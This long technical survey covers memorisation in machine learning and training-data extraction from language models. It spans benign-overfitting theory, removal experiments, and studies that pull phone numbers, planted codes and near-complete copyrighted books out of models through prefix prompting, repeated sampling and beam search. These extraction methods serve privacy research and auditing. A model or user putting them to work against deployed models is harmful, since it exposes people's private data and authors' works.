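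There are also linear regression problems in which a model has to fit most of the noise, without any subpopulations. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, study data whose inputs have equal variance in every direction, with $\gamma$ times as many parameters as examples and $\gamma$ above 1. The true parameters are random, with a squared length of about 1, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. They ask how large the average squared error on the training labels can be before predictions on new cases have to suffer. When the noise is low, the threshold is approximately

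$$\epsilon_\sigma^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1 - 1/\gamma}.$$

The training-error threshold is proportional to $\sigma^4$ because the best predictor in this setting is ridge regression with a penalty proportional to $\sigma^2$. When there is little noise, the penalty is small and leaves only a small fraction of each label unfitted. That fraction is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2$, and squaring it gives $\sigma^4$. Any method whose training error exceeds the threshold predicts worse than ridge regression. Once the training error passes a certain multiple of $\sigma^4$, the loss in accuracy grows at least in proportion to the training error.

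With twice as many parameters as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. The best predictor's error on a training label is typically 0.014, while the noise in that label is typically 0.1, so the predictor has fitted most of the noise.

Exact interpolation isn't required, and it is slightly less accurate. In this example, the minimum-norm interpolator's squared error on new cases is about 0.0004 higher than that of the best ridge regression. That difference would hardly matter to an attacker testing for membership, because even the ridge model typically misses a new label by about 0.7, fifty times as much as a training label. It has too few examples to learn more than about half of the signal. Its overfitting isn't benign, but no other method could do better with the same data.

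This result holds for every method whose parameters depend linearly on the labels, and for essentially every method if the noise and the true parameters are Gaussian. It weakens as the variances of the data become less equal. In the running example, the largest variance is 1,000 times the smallest. With that ratio and a noise variance of 1, the bound on the threshold is close to the noise variance, so it gives no reason to fit the noise. Cheng and colleagues note that their bounds are vacuous for settings with some variances close to zero, such as kernel regression. Most known examples of benign overfitting have very unequal variances, so the two sets of results mostly apply to different data.

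### Testing the theory by removing examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail theory on image classifiers. They trained between 2,000 and 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. To estimate each image's memorisation score, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Computing the scores directly would have meant retraining many times without each image, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images.

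On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. When inspected, the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual but correctly labelled pictures, ambiguous ones and mislabelled ones. When Feldman and Zhang removed that 32% and retrained, accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

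The theory also predicts that many memorised examples each help with a few new cases that resemble them. To check this, Feldman and Zhang measured how much each training image raised accuracy on each test image. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. These included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image.

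They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained. Overall accuracy dropped from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images seem to have helped almost only with their lookalikes, as the theory predicts. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving about 3% of its test images. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit, had only 35.

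Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text classification tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. They fine-tuned a small language model for each task and estimated how strongly the model memorised each example from the effect of giving that example slightly less weight in training. In all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy markedly more than removing random ones.

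Annotators had also marked individual phrases in the film reviews as positive or negative, so it was possible to measure whether memorised examples are unusual. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews and 15% in the least memorised tenth. A typical memorised review praises a film's promising start before calling it a failure.

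### How much accuracy really depends on memorisation

The removal experiments support the theory that memorising rare examples improves accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that the improvement is large. On ImageNet, removing the memorised third of the training set lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing a random third. Most of the accuracy remained after either removal.

Near-duplicates in the data also suggest that the 2.5-point drop on CIFAR-100 overstates how much memorisation helps on new photographs. Feldman and Zhang report that when a training image raised the accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same session. This was especially common in CIFAR-100. Memorisation helps when the test set contains copies of training images, but a deployed classifier may not encounter such copies. Duplicates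 don't explain the whole result, however, because more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar but separately taken pictures.

Removing an example also differs from training on it without memorising it. An unusual picture of a bee can teach a network something general about bees as well as supply one label, and deleting the picture removes both. In CIFAR-100, the loss of accuracy was concentrated on 888 test images, which is evidence against a large general effect, but the ImageNet comparison and the text experiments can't separate the two effects as well.

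An older objection comes from experiments in 2017 by Arpit and colleagues, who found that some regularisation techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels while barely affecting accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks must have memorised many real labels, because they still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but were right on at most 78% of new images. Two techniques kept networks just short of a perfect fit to the training data, and they were also the only two for which networks that fitted random labels less well had lower test accuracy.

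The most doubtful assumption is that the rest of the data doesn't predict a rare example's label. A model that has learned good general features may classify a rare bird correctly without memorising any examples of it. One of Feldman and Zhang's experiments is a limited test of this objection, because it used features from a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100. When they retrained only the final layer on random subsets, just 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that most of the memorisation takes place in the earlier layers. Features learned from entirely separate data would be a fairer test.

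### From labels to whole examples

A model can memorise a rare patient's diagnosis without storing the patient's test results. However, *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes problems in which an accurate model has to store a large part of many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

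In one of these problems, the model is trained on strings of $d$ bits, each labelled with its cluster, and has to name the cluster of a new string. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small set of positions, and the other bits are random.

Suppose strings have 1,000 bits, and each cluster fixes about 170 of them. Two strings from the same cluster agree on about 585 bits: the 170 fixed ones and, by chance, about half of the other 830. Strings from different clusters agree on about 500, give or take 15. A model can therefore recognise a new member of a cluster from a single training example by counting matching bits. But the model can't work out from one example which 170 bits are fixed, so it can't discard the other 830. If it kept only 170 bits chosen at random, a new string would match an example from its own cluster on about 14 more bits, on average, than an example from another cluster, with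 chance variation of 6 or 7. With hundreds of clusters, several wrong ones would often match just as well.

Brown and colleagues prove that this problem can't be avoided by a cleverer method. They measure memorisation by the mutual information between the training set $X$ and the model $M$, given the true distribution $P$. This is the number of bits that an observer learns about the training examples from the model if they already know everything about the clusters, including which positions are fixed. For suitable settings of the problem, every algorithm whose error is within a small constant of the lowest possible satisfies

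$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd).$$

The notation $\Omega(nd)$ means at least some fixed fraction of $nd$, the number of bits in the whole training set. Since the observer already knows the clusters, these bits concern only the random positions, which are irrelevant to the task. The result holds for any model and any training method.

The proof depends on singletons, which are training examples that are the only one from their cluster. With as many equally common clusters as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. For this problem, the method of proof can't show that a model stores more than about 72% of the singletons' bits, though Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure is close to 100%. They prove a figure close to 100% for a second problem, predicting the next symbol of a string. If some clusters are so rare that they will practically never come up again,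 the model has to store their examples too, for the same reason that it has to memorise the labels of outliers.

Their experiment tested whether an attacker can extract the bits. They generated 500 examples of 1,000 bits each from 500 equally common clusters, and trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. Both models fitted the training set perfectly. On new strings, their error rates were 37% and 38% respectively, mostly because about 37% of the clusters had no training example. On clusters with training examples, the error rates were 1.3% and 3.4%.

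The attacker knew a singleton's label but none of its bits, and could query the model for its probability for every label. One attack started from a random string and went through it bit by bit, keeping whichever value made the model more confident in the target label. The other tried both values of each bit inside many random strings and took a majority vote. The table gives the share of bits that each attack got wrong, averaged over 20 repetitions with 20 singletons each. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

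| Model | Bit-by-bit search | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Neural network | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Using the better attack for each model, the attacker recovered all of a singleton's bits from the logistic regression and nearly 98% from the network. About five-sixths of these bits were irrelevant to the singleton's label. The network stored this information before it could classify new strings from the same clusters. After about 750 training steps in one run, an attacker could already recover nearly 90% of the singletons' bits, while the network still misclassified almost every new string from their clusters.

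The setting favours the attacker, who knows the singleton's label, which no other example shares. This resembles the linear models with one label per example, from which an attacker can recover the inputs in full. Brown and colleagues warn that their theorem concerns mutual information and does not guarantee an efficient attack. The theorem shows that the model must contain the information, but it could be in a form that nobody could decode in a reasonable time. The experiment shows that the information is easy to extract from two simple models. The proof also assumes that clusters are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images or natural language. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption.

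### What more examples of the same kind change

A second example from a cluster helps the model discard irrelevant details. In the 1,000-bit problem, the two strings will differ in about 415 positions, so the model can rule out all of those as fixed. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, work out how quickly the required memorisation falls as the number of examples grows. In their results, $n$ is the number of training examples from one cluster, not the size of the whole training set.

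The paper's main problem uses real-valued inputs with $d$ coordinates. The model has to decide whether a new input comes from a particular cluster, a Gaussian cloud around an unknown centre, or from a background cloud around zero. The centre is just far enough from zero that one training example allows an error of 1%. Two members of the cluster then have a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate.

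This weak correlation forces the model to memorise. A strong data processing inequality limits the model's information about a new member of the cluster to at most about $1/d$ of its information about the training example, where $1/d$ is the square of the correlation. Recognising the new member requires a minimum amount of information about it that doesn't depend on $d$, so the model needs on the order of $d$ bits about the training example.

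The average of $n$ examples is about $\sqrt n$ times as strongly correlated with a new member of the cluster as a single example is, so the share of information that carries over to the new member is about $n$ times as large. Feldman and colleagues subtract the model's information about the cluster's centre, since that is legitimate learning, and find that for inputs with $d$ coordinates, the remaining memorisation must be at least of order $d/n$ bits. Ignoring constants, if inputs have 10,000 coordinates, the model must memorise about 10,000 bits from a cluster with one example, 1,000 bits in total from a cluster with ten, and 100 bits in total from a cluster with a hundred.

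A simple method comes close to this minimum when $n$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. It averages the examples and keeps only about $d/n$ of the coordinates. A developer could therefore reduce memorisation by collecting more examples, but only if the training method discards information it no longer needs. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training does this.

The rate depends on the problem. For a version with bits instead of real numbers, the requirement also falls roughly as $d/n$ at first. Once $n$ is somewhat above $\sqrt d$, it drops almost to zero, because a majority vote at each position reveals the cluster's centre. For the problem of Brown and colleagues, it falls as $d/4^n$, so each further example divides it by four, at least until $n$ reaches the order of $\log d$. Four examples are enough to identify most irrelevant positions there, because a random bit has a one in eight chance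 of staying the same across all four. Brown and colleagues proved that a model must store a fixed fraction of the singletons' bits in this problem, but that requirement shrinks quickly once each cluster has a few examples.

Feldman and colleagues extend the trade-off to datasets with many clusters of different sizes. The memorisation each cluster requires depends on how many training examples it has, and the smallest clusters require the most. Collecting more data therefore lowers the requirement for clusters that gain examples, but each new cluster with a single example adds on the order of $d$ bits.

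## What changes when the label is the next word?

An attacker has to supply the whole input to get a training label out of an interpolator. In a language model, each label is the next token of the training text and its input is the text before it, so each label the attacker recovers completes the next input. An attacker who has the start of a training passage may be able to get the rest, one token at a time.

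### From fitted tokens to reproduced text

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Ring Dana Whitlock on 202 555 0142 after six", and each word or digit is one token. In training, the sentence becomes a series of classification examples. After "Ring" the label is "Dana", after "Ring Dana" it is "Whitlock", and so on. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token.

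To generate text, a program runs the model on a prompt, uses the model's output probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from only the 40 most probable tokens.

Suppose the model has fitted the sentence, so that the true next token is its top prediction at every position. An attacker types "Ring Dana Whitlock on". The top prediction is 2, so greedy decoding appends 2. The prompt now matches the training text for one more token, so the next top prediction is also correct, and greedy decoding appends 0. This continues at every later position, so the model outputs the rest of the sentence exactly. The hospital program's fitted labels were useful only to someone who already had the patients' test results, but here the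 labels are the text itself, so an attacker who has the opening words can extract the rest.

A language model can't interpolate in quite the same sense as a regression. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) treats next-token prediction as classification over distinct contexts. A context such as "She is excellent at her role as a" can occur many times in the training set, followed by "doctor" in one place and "lawyer" in another. No model can predict both with certainty, so the average loss can't fall below the entropy of these continuations. If a context occurs only once, the model can fit its next token almost exactly. The token's probability can't reach exactly 1, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but greedy decoding will still output the token if it ranks first.

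To extract a particular person's phone number, the prefix has to be distinctive. If 1,000 training texts begin with "Call me on", each followed by a different phone number, a model that fits them perfectly gives each number a probability of 1 in 1,000. Anyone sampling from that model would get a real number every time, but couldn't choose whose. If the prefix includes a person's name, the model can put nearly all the probability on one number.

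### The probability of a whole passage

Let $x$ be the prefix and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the tokens that follow it in the training text. If $q$ denotes the probability of a token under the chosen decoding rule, the probability that one attempt produces the whole suffix is

$$p = q(y_1 \mid x)\, q(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots q(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

A model can predict each token well and still be very unlikely to generate a long passage in full. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the probability $p$ of generating the whole passage is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, $p$ is about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is about $10^{-15}$.

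If the program samples from the full vocabulary without adjusting the probabilities, $-\ln p$ is the model's total loss on the suffix. Lowering the training loss on a passage is then the same as raising the chance that the model emits it. If the total loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, then $p$ is above one half. Each token's probability must then also be above one half, so every training token ranks first and greedy decoding reproduces the suffix. For 50 tokens, this means an average loss below about 0.014 per token.

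Calculating $p$ doesn't require generating any text. As *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* explains, one pass over the true passage gives the probability of each token given the true text before it.

### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "discoverable extraction" for the split-passage test from the first section. Researchers usually get a yes-or-no result by running this test once with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time.

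Real users often sample, and they can try more than once. Hayes and colleagues therefore also define a probabilistic version. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

To make this chance at least $c$, an attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to a 50-token suffix and a 90% chance of success.

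| Probability of each token | Probability of the suffix | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.00515 | 446 |
| 0.5 | $8.9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ |

At a thousand samples per second, the last row would take about 82,000 years. When Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the observed success rates matched those calculated with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also applies the formula to models that can fill in tokens in orders other than left to right, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens at the steps where the model recovers them.

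Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling finds easily. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the open-weight model Pythia 12B ranks the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding picks the other token there and never returns to the passage, whereas sampling produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. Conversely, if every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always reproduces the suffix, but a single sample does so with a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-15}$.

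How large $p$ has to be depends on the question. The study of copyrighted books counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, or about 87% per token. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes a matched comparison and that an attacker can also generate within a realistic number of attempts. A suffix with a $p$ of $10^{-21}$ might pass the comparison, but an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once.

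An attacker who draws 446 samples also has to recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often possible for sensitive data, since the attacker can check a phone number or a credit card number by outside means.

### Tokens that the context cannot predict

In text, the counterpart of label noise is the tokens that the preceding text doesn't determine, such as the digits of a phone number or a random password. Ignoring patterns such as area codes, a model that had learned everything general about English but had never seen Dana's ten-digit number would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number a probability of about $10^{-10}$. If a model gives each digit 0.9 instead, the whole number has a probability of about 0.35, and the model can only have learned that from text containing the number. Many other tokens can be predicted without having seen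 the text they appear in, like the hospital's ordinary diagnoses.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to rewrite emails, and planted 64 emails whose rewritten version had to include a random four-digit code. In one condition, the code also appeared in the original email, so the model could copy it. In another, the researchers redacted it from the original. The labels were the same in both. After the models had trained on each planted email 64 times, the researchers gave them the emails with the code hidden. Every model trained on redacted emails produced all 64 codes under greedy decoding, while the models trained on visible codes produced none. When the researchers put a different code in the email, a model trained on visible codes copied that one. It had learned to copy, which was enough to fit the labels without memorising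 them.

Whether a code is unpredictable depends on what the model can work out. In a third condition, the email gave the code in binary, which determines its digits. Before fine-tuning, the two models tested in this condition could not convert the binary to those digits. After 64 repetitions, models trained this way could not produce the code either when it was hidden, but they generally ranked it higher among the 10,000 possible codes than models trained on visible codes did.

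### Why the test loss need not change

Like the interpolator in the running example, and for much the same reason, a model can fit an unpredictable token after one prefix with almost no effect elsewhere. Thrampoulidis studies a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained. Each context has a fixed vector $v$, each token has its own parameter vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. The model exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get probabilities.

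Suppose all ten digits have equal scores after "Ring Dana Whitlock on", and other tokens are negligible. Training can raise the score of the digit 2 by adding a multiple of the context's vector $v$ to that digit's parameters. An increase of 6.8 raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.99. In another context, whose vector's inner product with $v$ is 1% of $v$'s inner product with itself, the score rises by 0.068 and the probability goes from 0.1 to about 0.106. If the next digit there is random, the expected loss rises by about 0.0002 from an unavoidable 2.3. If the two context vectors are at right angles, the second context's predictions don't change. Real language models also adjust the vectors during training, so this example shows how such a fit is possible but doesn't prove that it happens.

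Dana's prefix almost never appears in fresh text, so what the model predicts after it has almost no effect on the average loss on fresh text. The model stores the number but rarely outputs it unless someone types the prefix.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to predict text one character at a time. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news, and stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest. Given the sentence up to "078-", the network produced the remaining digits under greedy decoding.

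The network had only about 600,000 parameters, so it couldn't have memorised all of the news. In a related test, the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits, so the parameters took up 0.6 megabytes, while the text compresses to 1.7 megabytes. They could still extract a planted random number. A model can therefore memorise one sequence without coming close to interpolating its whole training set.

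Larger models also keep their general performance when researchers plant text for them to memorise. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with insertions such as book passages and invented biographies containing random identifiers. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the researchers found no loss of general ability. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' questions. Accuracy rose from 56% to between 91% and 94% in every version they kept, including versions trained on redacted codes, in which the hidden code typically ranked first out of 10,000.

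### What the argument needs

To reproduce a training sequence, a model must fit that sequence almost exactly. If the model gives each of Dana's digits a probability of 0.2, twice the chance level, the whole number has a probability of about $10^{-7}$. An attacker would need about 22 million samples for a 90% chance of seeing it, and would still have to pick it out from the wrong numbers. The theorems on benign overfitting don't show that a model achieves this fit, because they assume interpolation from the start. A low test loss doesn't show it either, since a model can predict ordinary English well without having learned Dana's number.

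The attacker also needs a prefix that leads to the text. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The trained network assigned this number the highest probability of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the next. But after "The random number is", its top prediction for the first digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. A user who knew enough of the opening digits could still have recovered the rest.

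An attacker who sees the model's probabilities does not need those digits. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that keeps a list of partial numbers and always extends the most probable one. It found a planted nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every possibility.

Finding a prefix can be much easier than finding the 10,005 numbers in an input from the running example. Anyone can look up the opening of a published book, and a person's name followed by "phone:" is easy to guess. But the fifty tokens before a password in a private email may be known only to the sender and recipient.

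## How much training text can be extracted from language models?

Published figures range from under 1% of randomly chosen training passages to almost every page of a famous novel. Much of this variation comes from differences in which texts researchers tested and what they counted as successful extraction. Early studies also had only rough ways to tell memorised text from text that a capable model could have predicted without memorising it.

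### The first measurements

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted training text from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated a large amount of text with the model and selected samples to which it gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as a second language model. Of the 1,800 samples they checked, more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address and phone number, and some of the text appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 had memorised these sequences even though its average loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text. Many people had expected models that overfit so little to leak very little of their training data.

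Checking samples by hand gives only a minimum for how much text can be extracted. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead ran the split-passage test on the GPT-Neo models, whose training set, the Pile, is public. They used greedy decoding and 50-token suffixes. The share of passages that a model completed exactly rose with the number of copies in the training set and with the length of the prefix. It also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

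Those percentages are far higher than the rate for ordinary training text, because the researchers over-sampled repeated passages. For the Pile as a whole, they put the largest model's rate at at least 1%. They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web pages. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was memorised.

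One kind of study had extracted 600 sequences, while the other had put the figure at 1% of a training set. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated this large gap in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They prompted nine open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, then automatically searched each model's whole training set for matches of at least 50 tokens. Depending on the model, 0.16% to 1.44% of the generated tokens belonged to such matches, and a billion tokens of output contained 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token training sequences. The older attack had worked much better than anyone had been able to confirm. It was still untargeted, so the attacker couldn't choose which training text to extract.

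### Counting near matches

These studies checked one output per prompt and counted only exact matches. Researchers can now calculate the probability that sampling produces a given suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* extends this calculation to suffixes that differ from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions.

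Adding up the probabilities of all such variants is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with just two substitutions. But almost all of them are too improbable to matter. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's top prediction at no more than nine of the 50 steps, because each departure at least halves the probability. The researchers therefore keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound on the total probability with about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling can take 100,000 samples.

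One test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set. The share of passages that could be extracted was more than four times as high under the loosest criterion as under the strictest.

| Criterion | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding produces the suffix | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling produces it with probability 0.1% or more | 1.42% | 2.57% |

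For articles written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero.

The exact-match test misses more passages as models get larger. For *The Great Gatsby*, it missed 76 passages that the looser test found with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and 1,606 with the 70-billion-parameter version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact suffix had zero probability when the sampler chose among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. In one passage, the only difference was a space after a dash. The model produced that variant, which a reader and probably a judge would call a copy, 78% of the time.

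### Books in open-weight models

Averages over random passages are a poor guide to how much of any particular work can be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measured extraction of 200 books from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

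They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the last 50 (the suffix). A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The next table shows coverage for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Books3 was in the training data of all three models.

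| Model | Book | Probability ≥ 1% | ≥ 10% | ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

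*Sandman Slim* is more typical. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even at the study's lowest threshold, a probability of 0.1%, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages. Despite this low average, the model had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

Size explains only part of the difference between models. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had memorised far less of *Harry Potter*, and within each size class the newer Llama versions usually memorised more. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The researchers attributed such differences to training choices, such as whether the developer removed duplicates, but could not test this directly because developers rarely publish how they trained their models.

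Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix given to the model. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The gains levelled off as prefixes grew, and some passages were not extracted at any prefix length.

The method uses half of the text to recover the other half, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that someone could get a book out of the model. The researchers also tried to extract *Harry Potter* by giving Llama 3.1 70B only six tokens from the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and having it continue 50 tokens at a time from its own earlier output. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several of the most probable continuations at once. Their only other help was to insert a chapter heading whenever the model produced its end-of-text marker. The model produced a nearly exact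 copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested.

To check that the method wasn't counting lucky guesses, the researchers tested it where memorisation was impossible or unlikely. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only four short stretches of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, all of them famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotes, the most probable suffix in a novel published after Llama's training ended had a probability of around $10^{-16}$, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the study's threshold. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-8}$ would be far too probable for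 unseen prose, but the study would not have counted it as memorised.

### The matched comparison

To choose the threshold, Cooper and colleagues compare training text with similar text the model never saw, using the same prompts and scoring for both. Their simplest example is a prompt that asks a model to repeat a passage. OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training ended, so the high rate on training passages is no evidence of memorisation.

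They turn the comparison into a conformal test, a statistical test that relies only on how scores rank. Suppose a researcher has $N$ control passages that the model never saw, chosen in the same way as the passage $s$ under test. The score of each passage is the probability of its suffix. If the model had never seen $s$ either, its score would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores. The researcher calculates

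$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

and claims that the model memorised $s$ only if $\hat p(s)$ is no larger than a false-positive rate $\alpha$ fixed in advance. With 5,000 controls and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. An unseen passage will do that at most 5 times in 5,001. The argument needs no assumptions about how the model works or what shape the scores take.

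Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. They began with greedy decoding and suffixes of 10 tokens, or seven to eight words. The model completed 7.54% of the training passages correctly, but the false-positive rate calculated from the 2024 passages was 1.84%. The model would therefore have completed about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) without having seen the text in training, though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

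With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls. The 0.04% came from a single control passage, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. The conventional length of 50 tokens is therefore a sound choice. Studies that count much shorter matches without controls may be including a good deal of text that the model predicted without having memorised it.

The longer suffixes also reveal more memorisation when the comparison uses probabilities instead of greedy output. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, was 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token ones. Short suffixes are often easy to guess, so a short suffix must be almost certain before its probability is good evidence of memorisation, whereas a long suffix can be quite improbable and still be clearly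 more probable than any in the controls.

The guarantee depends on how closely the two sets of passages match. Entries from 2024 may contain new names and events, which would make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation and set the threshold too low. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites earlier work on this problem in widely used membership benchmarks, where a simple classifier could separate members from non-members by their vocabulary without using the model. The problem seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.74% against 0.04%, but it could matter for passages just above the threshold. The opposite error, in which some controls were in the training data after all, is safer because it raises the threshold and makes the test underestimate memorisation.

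A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, since a different prompt or a longer prefix might have revealed it.

### Memorised text that nobody would ever sample

A single book isn't a random sample from a population, so Cooper and colleagues handled books differently. They paired four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For instance, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published in 2025. They removed any quotations in the later books that could have been in the training data, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then took the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token suffix in each later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the earlier book.

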